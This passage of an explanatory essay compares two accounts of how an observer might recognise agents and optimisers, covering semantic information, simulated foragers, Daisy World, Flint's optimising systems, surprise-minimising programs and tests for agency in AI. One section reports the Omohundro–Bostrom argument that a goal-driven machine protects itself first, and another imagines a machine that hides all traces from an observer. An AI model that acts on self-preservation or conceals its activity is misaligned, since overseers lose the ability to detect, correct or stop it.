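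Information also requires energy, with a thermodynamic minimum of about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit at room temperature. Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare this with the energy in a hamburger, a million joules, when the hamburger is in one of two places and there is time to visit only one. Knowing the right place gains half a million joules on average, more than 10<sup>26</sup> times the minimum energy for the bit. Their "thermodynamic multiplier" is the value of information divided by the mutual information, and it is about 9.5 for the food-seeker.

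### Rocks, hurricanes and birds

Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate the test with three thought experiments. In one, we follow many rocks in fields for a year. If we swap the rocks between fields, they crumble no faster. Rocks change very slowly wherever they are, so the value of their information is close to zero.

A hurricane is a harder case because it depends on a constant flow of energy from warm sea to cold air. Suppose we follow hurricanes over the Caribbean in summer for an hour and move each one to another stretch of warm sea under cold air. Each will last about as long as it would have anyway, because it needs heat but not information about where the heat is. Scrambling can therefore distinguish a hurricane from an organism, while cutting off the energy supply cannot.

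The third case is a population of birds that have hidden food in a forest and remember where it is. If we move the birds to random surroundings, they cannot find their food and more of them die over the next year, so the value of their information is high.

The birds have this information from the start, but a swimming bacterium keeps acquiring information about where the food is. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure this with "transfer entropy", the number of extra bits we learn about a system's next state from the environment's present state when we already know the system's own present state. To scramble this information, we would leave the starting conditions alone and interfere with the bacterium's sensing as it swims.

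The explorer could adapt the test to the slurry. Suppose it starts to produce heat shortly before sunset. She could put some of it in a box that provides the usual hours of light and warmth, but half a day late. The slurry would receive as much energy as before, but any internal clock would now be wrong. If it breaks up in this box but survives in an identical box that keeps local time, its survival depends on information about the time of day. She would have to divide the slurry or repeat the experiment many times, because the entropies in the formula describe a range of cases and she cannot estimate them from one.

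### Finding agents automatically

In all these examples, someone has already decided what the system is. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that one could instead search over different ways of dividing the world into system and environment, different time spans and different starting conditions, and keep those that give the highest value or amount of semantic information. They propose that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information, so the search would locate agents without anyone having to specify their boundaries first.

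They left this search for future work, including the question of which measure to maximise. The review *Hybrid Life* (2022) calls the link between semantic information and autonomous agents a conjecture. The search would also be enormous, because a world described by n variables can be divided in 2<sup>n</sup> − 2 ways, and each division would need its own set of scrambles. Four variables give 14 divisions, 30 give more than a billion, and the 128 particles in Friston's simulated soup give about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>.

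A search over so many possibilities may also find high scores by chance. The explorer would have better evidence if a division found under one set of conditions also scored highly under another.

### Simulated foragers

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply the theory to a fairly realistic model of an organism. Its forager moves in straight lines across a square where items of food appear and decay at random. Moving uses fuel, each item of food restores a tenth of a full tank, and the forager dies when the tank is empty. It can detect food four units away but has to come within one unit to collect it.

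To scramble the forager's information, they added errors to the direction it set off in after detecting food. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 levels of error. The full theory would have required probabilities for every combination of forager and food, so they considered only the nearest item. They also measured viability by average lifetime instead of negative entropy.

Small errors in direction did almost no harm. A forager that sets off up to about 14.5 degrees off course still passes close enough to collect the food, even when the food is at the edge of its detection range. It therefore needs log<sub>2</sub>(π/arcsin(r/R)) bits per detection, where r is the collecting distance and R is the detection distance. With r = 1 and R = 4, this threshold is about 3.6 bits. More information shortens the forager's path slightly but hardly lengthens its life. Below the threshold, it begins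 to miss food and its lifetime falls steeply. The threshold was the same for four search strategies, including a random walk, and did not depend on the forager's speed.

Since the threshold follows from the geometry of the model, the study is more useful as a guide to applying the theory than as evidence about real animals. It also suggests that the test can miss living things. Sowinski and colleagues calculate that a forager with a useless sensor and half a tank of fuel has an average lifetime of 0.5/(1 − v/v*), measured in full tanks, where v is its speed and v* is the speed at which it would run into food by chance as fast as it burned fuel. At two-fifths of v*, the speed in their main simulations, it lasts for 0.83 tanks. At nine-tenths of v* it lasts for five, and close to v* it hardly ever starves. An organism surrounded by food may therefore get the same test result as a hurricane.

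*Semantic Information in MC* (Brand, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied the theory to a simulated bacterium. The bacterium moves at random when the amount of food nearby falls or there is none, and otherwise keeps going straight. It starves after 20 steps without food, and the food source moves from time to time. The paper found that the amount of information the bacterium could use to improve its chances of survival depended heavily on its environment.

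### Chemical gardens

A chemical garden is a plant-like structure that grows when metal salts react in a solution. It is not alive, so it could help show whether simple chemistry can begin to use information. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, describe an experiment that would test this, but they report no results. Electrodes would apply a varying voltage to the garden, controlled by an "epsilon machine", a model that generates patterns by moving between hidden states. The experimenters would gradually make the voltage pattern more complex and see whether changes inside the garden became more complex too. If the garden did not learn from the pattern, they would expect little or no mutual information between the pattern and those changes.

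Universe Today's *Life Is Just Matter With Meaning* presents this experiment as a test that could falsify the theory, but a negative result would not refute it, because the theory does not predict that any particular mixture of salts will learn. A positive result would not be enough to confirm it either, because a loudspeaker also moves in patterns as complex as the signal that drives it. Bartlett and colleagues accept that there must also be feedback through which processing information makes the system more viable. To show this, the experimenters would have to scramble the match between the garden and the voltage and find that the garden broke down sooner.

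Another experiment they describe relates more directly to survival. In a flow reactor, molecules copy themselves under light that alternates between weak and strong. Each kind of light favours different molecules. If the mixture retains a trace of recent conditions, and those conditions tend to last, it should produce copies faster. The experimenters could then compare the increase in growth with the information that one period of light carries about the next.

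### A model planet

Daisy World is an imaginary planet that Andrew Watson and James Lovelock used to show how life could regulate a climate without intending to. Black daisies warm the planet by absorbing sunlight, while white ones cool it by reflecting sunlight. Black daisies do better when the planet is cold and white ones when it is hot, so the temperature stays within the range daisies can tolerate even as their star grows brighter.

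In *Exo-Daisy World* (2024), Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank added random fluctuations in the star's brightness. They treated the two daisy populations as the system and the temperature and starlight as the environment, and defined viability as the share of habitable land that daisies covered. Most of their simulations fell into two groups, one with few daisies and little mutual information, and the other with many daisies and high mutual information. Daisy cover rose sharply at about 2.5 bits of mutual information and again at about 3.5 bits, out of a maximum of about 4.64, though these figures depend on how finely they divided the measurements. The researchers suggest that a biosphere may need the higher amount to establish itself and the lower amount to survive.

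They left out the scrambling because trying every possible intervention would have taken too much computing. They therefore do not claim to have found a strict threshold. Without the scrambling, the results show that information and survival are correlated, but not that the daisies need the information to survive. Part of the correlation is also automatic, because daisy cover never varies on a planet with no daisies and so cannot carry any information about the temperature.

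They also found that where daisies thrived, the planet's temperature usually followed the star's brightness less closely than it would have without them. An astronomer could in principle look for this from a distance. But the temperature of a lifeless planet that heats and cools slowly would also not follow short-term changes in its star's brightness.

### Choices that affect the result

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a system can have low entropy without being alive. A bird frozen solid has lower entropy than a living one, so if a bird's memory led it into a deadly frost, the formula could give that memory a positive value. They mention two alternatives to negative entropy. One is the probability that the system is in a state in which it can still maintain itself, but this requires knowing which states those are, and nobody can list them even for *E. coli*. The other is the system's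 distance from equilibrium, but a system that exchanges energy with several surroundings at once may have no equilibrium to measure from. This problem did not arise in the forager and daisy studies because the researchers had decided in advance what would count as dying, which the explorer cannot do for the slurry.

The choice of time span can also reverse the result. After an hour, the birds that have lost their hidden food are not yet starving, and after a century all the birds are dead whatever they knew, so the value of their information is close to zero in both cases. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) also notes that the calculated amount depends strictly on the chosen moment. An observer who does not know a system's natural pace should try a wide range of time spans.

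The result also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If we count the bird and the forest as one system, the bird's memory is no longer information about the environment. A system may also survive because of information that something else holds. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of an artificial pancreas, a device that measures a person's blood glucose and supplies insulin. A similar question arises for AI systems that depend on people for their upkeep. In a simulated grid of cells, LuValle and colleagues widened the region they treated as the agent from 6 cells to 20. The surroundings had influenced the agent more than it influenced them, but this reversed after the change. The change also altered which cells followed which rules, so the researchers do not attribute the reversal to the choice of boundary alone.

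A match between a system and its surroundings can also arise without any sensing. Suppose a desert has limestone, while in a nearby valley rain dissolved all the limestone long ago and left only granite. The type of rock now carries information about the climate. If we swapped rocks between the two places and waited long enough, the limestone in the valley would dissolve, so the value of this information would be positive. By the formula, the rocks would have semantic information, although the match arose only because rain removed the limestone from the valley. To rule this out, the explorer would have to check whether the slurry changes what it does when its surroundings change, and whether that change helps it.

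Nobody can scramble the information on a planet many light years away. A flare from its star would disturb that information but would also alter the planet's energy supply, so astronomers could not separate the effect of wrong information from the effect of extra heat. The test is more practical for a lander. Bartlett and colleagues suggest a "poke it and look for a response" approach for samples on site, in which instruments would measure how information flows through the sample after a stimulus.

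### Survival and intelligence

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a high level of semantic information is necessary for life, though perhaps not sufficient. Whether it is necessary depends on the time span, since a dry seed in a jar may get through a winter almost as passively as a pebble. The test is an even weaker guide to intelligence. The simulated bacterium uses information to survive, but it follows one fixed rule and can solve only one problem, while Yudkowsky's definition requires success in many domains.

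The test can also overlook information that matters for reasons other than survival. In *Causal Leverage Density*, Bartlett (2024) gives the example of the Buddha, whose teachings changed the world but probably had little effect on how long he or his family line survived. Bartlett proposes dropping viability and measuring how much the future of the wider world changes when some information is scrambled. He compares the distributions of possible futures with and without the scrambling using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much distributions differ, and divides the result by the number of bits scrambled.

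This version could apply to a book or a neural network as well as an organism. But the divergence between two distributions is never more than 1 bit, so a body of teachings a million bits long could score at most one in a million, however much it changed history. Like the optimisation account, the measure is based on a system's effects on the world, but it does not rank outcomes, so it cannot distinguish steering from other influence. The position of one loose stone above a snowfield would score far higher than the teachings if it determined whether an avalanche buried a village.

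## Where the two accounts agree and where they come apart

A loose stone can start an avalanche that buries a village, but if someone moved the stone beforehand, nothing would act to replace the missing avalanche. A system that steers towards an outcome does compensate for disturbances. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) uses this difference to define an optimising system, and the definition shares a feature with each account. An optimising system tends to move from a broad set of starting states, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way. The small target is also part of the optimisation account. Recovery from disturbance is what the explorer was looking for when she pushed a rod through the slurry.

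One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusts the guess to bring its square closer to 2. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still ends at about 1.414, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. Flint counts every number the computer can store as a possible starting point, which is too broad. With his settings, changing the guess to 3 still leads to 1.414, but −3 leads to −1.414, and 30 leads to larger and larger numbers.

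A building site can also be an optimising system. If someone removes a few walls at night, the builders put them back the next day. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. Neither is a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a push.

Flint describes three ways in which optimising systems differ, and a ball in a valley illustrates all of them:

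- **Robustness** is the range of disturbances a system can overcome. The ball still reaches the bottom if someone moves it or gives it a shove, but a barrier across the slope will stop it. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift it over the barrier.
- **Duality** is how clearly we can separate the part that does the optimising from the part it acts on. The robot is clearly separate from the ball. A tree, which can grow back after someone cuts through its trunk, has no such division.
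- **Retargetability** is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target without making it less robust. Changing a few memory cells might make the robot carry the ball uphill, but no tiny change would make gravity do so. To give a tree leaves of a different shape, someone would have to change the DNA in all its cells at once.

The robot also makes the system more fragile in one respect, since a single wrong bit in its memory could disable it.

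Yudkowsky's measure, optimisation power, depends on how improbable the result was, while Flint's test depends on whether the system would still have reached it after a disturbance. The ball passes Flint's test, if only weakly, but its optimisation power is close to zero once the baseline includes gravity. The grey block's gears may be extremely improbable, but the block fails Flint's test because a wheel stays bent if the explorer bends it. Flint's test can detect optimisation only while it is happening, so it would have worked on the block's makers but not on the finished block.

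In return, the explorer no longer needs to know what the planet would be like without optimisers, because she can disturb a system and watch what happens. She still needs a way to compare the sizes of the target and the basin. If the ball can start in any of 1,024 places and always ends in the same one, the possibilities have narrowed by 10 bits. But one reader of Flint's essay pointed out that we could add variables that always reset to zero to our description of any system, which would make its basin as large as we liked without changing the size of its target.

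Another reader asked about a metal bar that starts with hot and cold patches and ends at an even temperature. If we count patterns of temperature, the bar moves from a huge basin to a tiny target. If we count arrangements of atoms, nearly all of them correspond to an even temperature, so the target fills almost the whole basin. Flint uses the second count to explain why the universe, as it moves towards equilibrium, is at most an extremely weak optimising system.

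A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* objected that Flint's definition leaves out learning. In the reviewer's view, an agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in. The definition would put AI in the same category as a pandemic or runaway global warming. The reviewer links this point to the "cross-domain" part of Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence, which a recovery test in one setting cannot check.

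### Bottle caps and the Game of Life

Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that some definitions would make a bottle cap an optimiser, because it keeps water molecules inside a bottle and there are far fewer arrangements with all the water inside than with some of it outside. Flint replies that the cap only keeps the water where it already is. The target is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule moved outside has no tendency to return. The same reply excludes a stone, which is hard to exclude under the free energy principle.

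But the reply may exclude too much. One reader imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a certain position for as long as possible, and which gives up the goal as soon as a piece moves. Its target and basin are identical, so it fails Flint's definition even if it is very good at keeping people away from the board. Many animals also survive by avoiding harm they could not recover from. The explorer should therefore watch what the slurry does before a disturbance as well as after it.

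In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar (2021) tried to make Flint's ideas exact in a very simple world. John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The game has no built-in boundary between an agent and its surroundings, since both consist of cells. Krakovna and Kumar call a pattern robust for a target, within a given set of surroundings, if the board eventually reaches the target when the pattern is placed in any of them.

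| Pattern | What it does | Flint's counterpart | Optimising system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Four live cells stay as they are | Bottle cap | No |
| Glider | Travels across the board and does not return to its path if something diverts it | Satellite | No |
| Eater | Destroys gliders that reach it from the right direction and regains its own shape | Ball in a valley | Yes |
| Mobile eater (hypothetical) | Moves around and consumes other patterns | Ball in a valley with a robot | Yes |

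The eater's target is a board that is empty except for the eater. To reach it, the eater must remove the glider and repair itself, so the same behaviour counts as both optimisation and maintenance.

Krakovna and Kumar at first counted the empty board as an optimising system too, because a few stray live cells soon die out and leave it empty again. They changed their minds when they realised that every finite pattern recovers from distant stray cells in this way. They also left open how to measure the size of a target or a set of surroundings, so anyone using their definitions to sort patterns still has to judge which targets and disturbances matter.

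They suggest that it may be hard for a pattern to be both robust and retargetable. Some patterns in the game work as computers, and changing the input gives them a new target. But a stray glider could also change the input, and the pattern would then miss its original target. If this holds more generally, an observer who disturbs a very flexible agent may change its goal and wrongly conclude that it never had one.

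### Goals as probability distributions

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) links the two accounts mathematically by turning utilities into probabilities. It starts with efficient codes, which give shorter descriptions to more probable states, so that a state with probability q takes −log<sub>2</sub> q bits. Suppose we design a code for building sites on the assumption that they probably contain a finished house. A site with a pile of timber will then have a long description, and builders shorten it by turning the timber into a house.

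Wentworth shows that we can describe the pursuit of any goal in this way. If u(x) is the utility of outcome x, the corresponding probability is

q(x) = 2<sup>u(x)</sup>/Z,

where Z is the sum of 2<sup>u</sup> over all outcomes and makes the probabilities add up to one. If the outcomes actually occur with probabilities p(x), their average description length is called the cross-entropy of p relative to q:

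cross-entropy = −Σ p(x) log<sub>2</sub> q(x) = log<sub>2</sub> Z − expected utility.

Z does not depend on what the agent does, so each unit of expected utility the agent gains reduces the cross-entropy by one bit. Maximising expected utility is therefore the same as minimising cross-entropy.

Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 0 and 2. Then 2<sup>u</sup> is 1 for the worse outcome and 4 for the better one, so Z is 5 and the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The descriptions take 2.32 and 0.32 bits.

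| Actual chance of the better outcome | Expected utility | Cross-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.32 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.52 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 0.32 |

The agent does best by making the better outcome certain, rather than by matching the 80 per cent probability in q, because cross-entropy is the sum of the entropy of the outcomes and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q. At 80 per cent, the divergence is zero but the entropy is 0.72 bits. At 100 per cent, the entropy is zero and the divergence is only 0.32 bits. Wentworth points out that if the agent cannot change the entropy, it can pursue the goal only by reducing the divergence, which means making the world resemble q as closely as possible.

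Wentworth's account looks very much like Friston's free energy principle, in which an organism keeps its average surprisal low. But Friston takes the probabilities from how often the system occupies each state, while Wentworth takes them from the goal.

For this reason, the translation does not turn every goal into a goal of survival. Suppose a demolition robot assigns a utility of 0 to staying intact and 2 to blowing itself up along with a building. Its distribution then gives destruction a probability of 0.8, so the robot reduces the cross-entropy from 2.32 bits to 0.32 by destroying itself. Reducing cross-entropy amounts to self-maintenance only if the distribution gives higher probability to states in which the system survives.

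The translation also does not give a usable measure of optimisation, because the number of bits depends on the arbitrary unit of utility. If we double the utilities to 0 and 4, the agent makes the same choices, but raising the chance of the better outcome from 50 to 90 per cent saves 1.6 bits instead of 0.8.

### Programs that avoid surprise

A system's distribution can also come from its own experience. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained programs by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to obtain more reward. The only reward was for avoiding surprise. After each action, a statistical model estimated the new state's probability from the states the program had already been in during that episode. The reward was the logarithm of this probability, so the program earned more for familiar states than for unfamiliar ones. The model then took the new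 state into account, so a program could also earn more later by making a state familiar.

The researchers chose settings in which surprising things happen even if the program does nothing useful. In Tetris, for instance, blocks keep falling and pile up. The researchers compared their programs with others rewarded for seeking novelty.

| Setting | Programs that avoided surprise | Programs that sought novelty |
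|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Played almost perfectly and stopped losing games | Made more and more varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse |
| Two scenarios from the shooting game Doom | Learned to dodge fireballs | Did worse as training went on |
| A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff | Braced itself and stopped at the edge | Jumped off |
| A humanoid on a pedestal, with objects flying at it | Kept its balance | Jumped off |
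| A humanoid on a treadmill | Jumped forward to stay on for longer | Rolled around |

In Tetris, the surprise-avoiding program did as well as one trained directly not to lose. None of the rewards was defined in terms of winning, fireballs or falling, yet the programs reached outcomes that rank high by each game's standards. This is the best experimental evidence here that a drive to stay in familiar states can produce what an observer would call optimisation.

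The programs could also accept a surprise now to avoid more later. In a maze called the Haunted House, enemies chase the program until it finds its way through randomly placed doors to a safe room. Searching for the doors brings surprises, but the safe room is very predictable. The program did not explore enough to find the room until the researchers added a reward for visiting new places, after which it learned to search for the doors. Similarly, the humanoid on the treadmill walked well only with an added reward for novelty.

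Berseth and colleagues also gave the Tetris program a goal by filling its model with examples of a chosen arrangement of blocks, such as a box or a chequerboard. The program then built that arrangement. This is close to Wentworth's translation, since the researchers specified the goal by choosing which states would be probable under the program's model.

The results depend heavily on the setting. The researchers measured the entropy of the programs' states, or how varied they were, relative to random play. In Tetris, avoiding surprise reduced entropy by 11.9 on their scale, while seeking novelty increased it by only 1.5, because random play already produces a great deal of variety. In the Atari game Berzerk, avoiding surprise reduced it by 2.9 and seeking novelty increased it by 17.2. The researchers expected their method to do poorly in most Atari games, where little happens unless the player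 acts. What a program can observe also affects which states count as surprising, and so how it behaves.

The programs did not maintain themselves as a bacterium does, either. Losing a game reduced their reward but did not damage the computer they ran on, which people kept powered. Avoiding surprise can also be useful as a secondary aim. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added a small reward for avoiding surprise to a program that sets energy prices, and found that simulated energy use became steadier.

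### The dark room

If people and animals only try to avoid surprise, it is hard to see why they don't find a dark room and stay in it. A reader of Wentworth's essay raised this question about the claim that all human behaviour is an attempt to predict the world. Berseth and colleagues similarly accept that their own method may find a trivial solution in a world where nothing happens. In the Haunted House, the program's best strategy was to find a quiet room.

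One reply is that even a dark room does not keep everything constant. A person who stays there gets hungry, and her blood sugar eventually leaves its normal range. In Ashby's terms, she has to leave the room to keep her essential variables within their limits. This explains why she goes out to eat, but not why she might then go to a concert.

The reader suggested another reply, without being convinced by it. Perhaps people first predict a world they would like, then change the real one until the prediction comes true. If someone expects to spend only one hour in 1,000 in an empty dark room, being there has a surprisal of about 10 bits.

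This works only if her expectations stay the same. If they came from recent experience, as the Tetris program's did, she would come to expect the room after a few weeks in it. Some of her expectations must therefore be fixed, favouring food, company and music whatever has happened lately. But fixed expectations of this kind serve the same purpose as a ranking of outcomes, so the maintenance account can explain why she leaves the room for a concert only by including something very like the goals of the optimisation account.

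### Survival as a means to other goals

The two accounts may also be linked in practice, because most goals are easier to achieve if the thing pursuing them continues to exist. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make as many gears as possible in 100 days. It can make one a day, but each day there is a 2 per cent chance that a storm will destroy the machine before it makes that day's gear. If it starts work at once, it will make about 43 gears on average. If it spends the first ten days building a shelter that removes the danger, it will make about 74. The machine does better by protecting itself first, even though survival is not part of its goal.

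The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument about AI systems in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it. It implies that a capable optimiser with a long-term goal will often look to an observer like a self-maintaining system, whatever the goal is. The argument does not cover the demolition robot, which has no reason to survive its task, or a machine that could build a better gear-maker and might serve its goal better by using itself for parts.

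The inference from maintaining improbable states to optimisation is more reliable than the reverse. If a system keeps itself in a narrow range of states that would otherwise be very improbable, it scores highly on a ranking that puts those states first. The slurry therefore has some optimisation power if its goal is to remain slurry. But intelligence requires more than this goal, which may be the only one the slurry has.

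Some recent theories use physics to connect the two accounts. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) defines intelligence as the goal-directed work a system does on its surroundings, divided by the information it processes irreversibly. Fagan calculates this work by subtracting what would have happened if the system had been passive, much as the optimisation account uses a baseline. Processing information irreversibly always dissipates energy, so a system scores higher if it does more goal-directed work with less waste.

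Fagan also describes goal-directed work as a way of organising dissipation, the process by which concentrated energy spreads out and becomes less useful. He compares it to a fluid heated from below. When the heating is strong enough, the fluid starts to circulate in regular cells, which carry heat upwards faster than a still fluid would. On this view, intelligent behaviour is a more elaborate way for energy to flow and arises for similar physical reasons.

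The comparison shows how order can arise from a flow of energy, but the fluid has no goal. To use Fagan's formula, someone must specify which work counts as goal-directed, so an observer cannot learn a system's goal from the physics. Efficiency also differs from intelligence in the ordinary sense. A float valve that keeps a water tank full may do more useful work per bit than a person with a bucket because it processes so little information.

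In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) define goal-directedness as maintenance biased towards keeping a system viable, which links goals to survival by definition. They consider persistence and recovery too permissive as tests of agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurring behaviour. An important difference for them is the source of the standard of success. A person chooses a thermostat's temperature, but a cell's standard comes from within, because the cell makes and repairs the parts that keep it alive. They also require an agent to adjust its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation of possible futures. If the slurry starts to produce heat before sunset, that would be a reason to look for such anticipation.

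This view conflicts with the optimisation account over systems like Deep Blue. By López-Díaz and Gershenson's standard, Deep Blue's goal of winning is not really its own, because its programmers gave it that goal and losing does not threaten its existence. In Yudkowsky's account this makes no difference, because a win against Kasparov is equally improbable wherever the goal came from. The disagreement is partly about what a goal is, so more precise measurements would not settle it. The optimisation account's broader notion of a goal is more useful for an explorer who wants to predict what a machine will do.

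### An agent that leaves no trace

Some agents would be detectable on one account but not the other. Suppose there is a machine on the explorer's planet whose only goal is for the planet to end up as it would have been if the machine had never existed. It fills in its tracks and puts back every stone it moves. The result is what the baseline predicts, so the machine's optimisation power is close to zero. A more intelligent machine would remove its traces more thoroughly and score even lower.

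We could get a higher score by comparing the machine with a clumsy one that leaves tracks everywhere, but Demski's objection applies here too, because we would already need to know about the machine. Flint's test would not help either. If the explorer moved a rock, the machine would leave it in its new place, since she would have moved it anyway.

The maintenance account gives her a better chance of finding the machine. While it is running, it has to take in energy and give off heat, though it might hide the heat near a hot spring. She could find it by looking for something that uses energy, without knowing anything about its goal. If the machine took itself apart and scattered the pieces, she could not use either account to tell that it had ever been there.

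### Where the observer draws the boundary

Both accounts assume that observers can identify the system they are studying. In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) argues that whether a system has a goal depends on where the observer draws its boundary. When many starting states lead to a few final ones, the system's entropy falls. Conversely, Samengo claims, whenever a system's entropy falls, an observer can treat the final states as its goal.

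Her main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a small door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass only from right to left, until all the gas is on the left. Suppose there are 100 molecules, and each is equally likely to start on either side. As the gas collects on the left, its entropy falls by 100 bits, and an observer who cannot see the demon might say that the gas has a goal of shrinking. But the demon's memory now holds 100 bits about where the molecules started. If we count the demon as part of the system, the total entropy has not changed and the apparent goal disappears.

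Taken alone, Samengo's rule assigns goals to too many things. A hot stone loses entropy as it cools at night, and it ends at the same temperature however hot it was at first, so we could say that its goal is to be cold. She replies that people attribute purposes only when they see no obvious source of order, or when the source would take too much effort to describe. The attribution also has to lead to good predictions. If the demon works only on some days, an observer who believes that the gas wants to shrink will be wrong on the others. The boundary is therefore a choice, though some choices lead to better predictions.

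Fagan proposes choosing the boundary that gives the system the highest efficiency, though this requires specifying a goal first. Flint prefers not to divide the system at all. Filan had asked whether a person's liver is an optimiser of her income, since she would earn nothing without it. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that there may be no fact about which part does the optimising.

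The explorer cannot so easily avoid the question of where to draw the boundary. If a hot spring under the rock hollow warms the slurry at night, and she draws the boundary around the slurry alone, she will wrongly conclude that the slurry warms itself. She could test this by moving some of the slurry to a place with no spring and seeing whether it still stays warm.

### The test cases compared

The verdicts below assume a baseline that includes raw materials and the laws of physics but no life or makers. Under the maintenance account, the verdict depends on whether a thing maintains itself in surroundings that would otherwise destroy it, and whether it uses information to do so.

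| Test case | Optimisation account | Maintenance account |
|---|---|---|
| Star | **No.** A large enough cloud of hydrogen will normally form one. | **No.** It holds its size by burning fuel, but does not need information about its surroundings. |
| Hurricane | **No.** Hurricanes are to be expected over warm seas. | **No.** It needs a supply of heat, but scrambling its information makes little difference. |
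| Ball in a valley | **No.** Gravity makes the bottom the likely outcome, although the ball passes Flint's weaker test. | **No.** It returns after a push, but needs no energy to stay where it is. |
| Thermostat | **Yes, narrowly.** The room would rarely stay so close to one temperature without it, but it controls only one variable. | **No.** It maintains the room and not itself, and someone else sets the temperature. |
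| Bacterium | **Yes.** Its structure is extremely improbable without natural selection, and it can steer towards food. | **Yes.** It feeds and repairs itself, and can use information about food to survive. |
| Chess program | **Yes, narrowly.** Random moves would almost never beat a world champion, but it can only play chess. | **No.** People supply its power and repairs, and losing a game does it no harm. |
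| Abandoned machine | **Yes, as a product.** Its gears are evidence of an optimiser in the past, though not necessarily of a mind. | **No.** It does nothing to resist decay, whatever its makers once did to stay alive. |

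## Applying the two accounts to AI systems

An observer who wants to know whether a language model has goals has several advantages over the explorer. A language model is a program that learns to predict text and can then answer questions and carry out tasks. The observer knows that people built it and can run it as often as needed under chosen conditions. The observer can also inspect its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, although nobody can simply read a goal off them. Researchers have used these advantages to develop several tests based on the optimisation account.

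### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of explaining what a system does. A "device" explanation gives a rule that links each input to a response. An "agent" explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually does whatever best achieves it. A falling stone is easier to explain as a device, because a wish to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola. For a thermostat, the two explanations are about equally simple. For AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, a device explanation would be an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the agent explanation is just that it tries to win.

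The comparison takes three steps:

1. Give each kind of explanation a prior probability of one half, and divide it among the particular rules or goals.
2. Calculate how probable the observed behaviour is under each kind.
3. Use Bayes' theorem to find which kind is now more probable.

The researchers tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and the square in front of it, which still allows about 280 trillion rules. An agent tried to reach one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. The odds below follow from the probabilities they published.

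| Path of the triangle | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | 270 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned to another | Agent, if agents may change their goals | 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

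The answer depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. If the observer assumed that agents could not change their goals, the odds for the fourth path would be about a trillion to one in favour of a device. If a device may be any program, including one that works out the best route to a balloon, the odds can favour an agent only by a limited margin. The researchers also chose the triangle's paths, so the odds show which explanation fits a path better, not what was moving the triangle.

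### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world in a different way. The paper argues that an observer should look at more than what a system actually does, using the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock's behaviour perfectly fits the goal of stopping the water, but the rock would not adapt if someone widened the pipe.

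Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only three times in four. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time. The experimenters then move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and run enough trials for the mouse to learn this. If the mouse still chooses right, it gets the cheese only 30 per cent of the time, so a mouse that wants cheese will switch to the left.

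To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenters cut the links between the variables one at a time. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops adjusting to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If its choices affect nothing, it also stops adjusting to the location of the cheese, so it made its earlier adjustments for their consequences. Kenton and colleagues proved that a systematic version of this procedure correctly identifies every decision and goal, but only under strong assumptions. One is that agents always make the best available choice, which real mice and programs do not.

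A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on whenever the room got too cold. But its designers would have adapted, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The finished program no longer learns, but the training process would have produced a different program in a different world.

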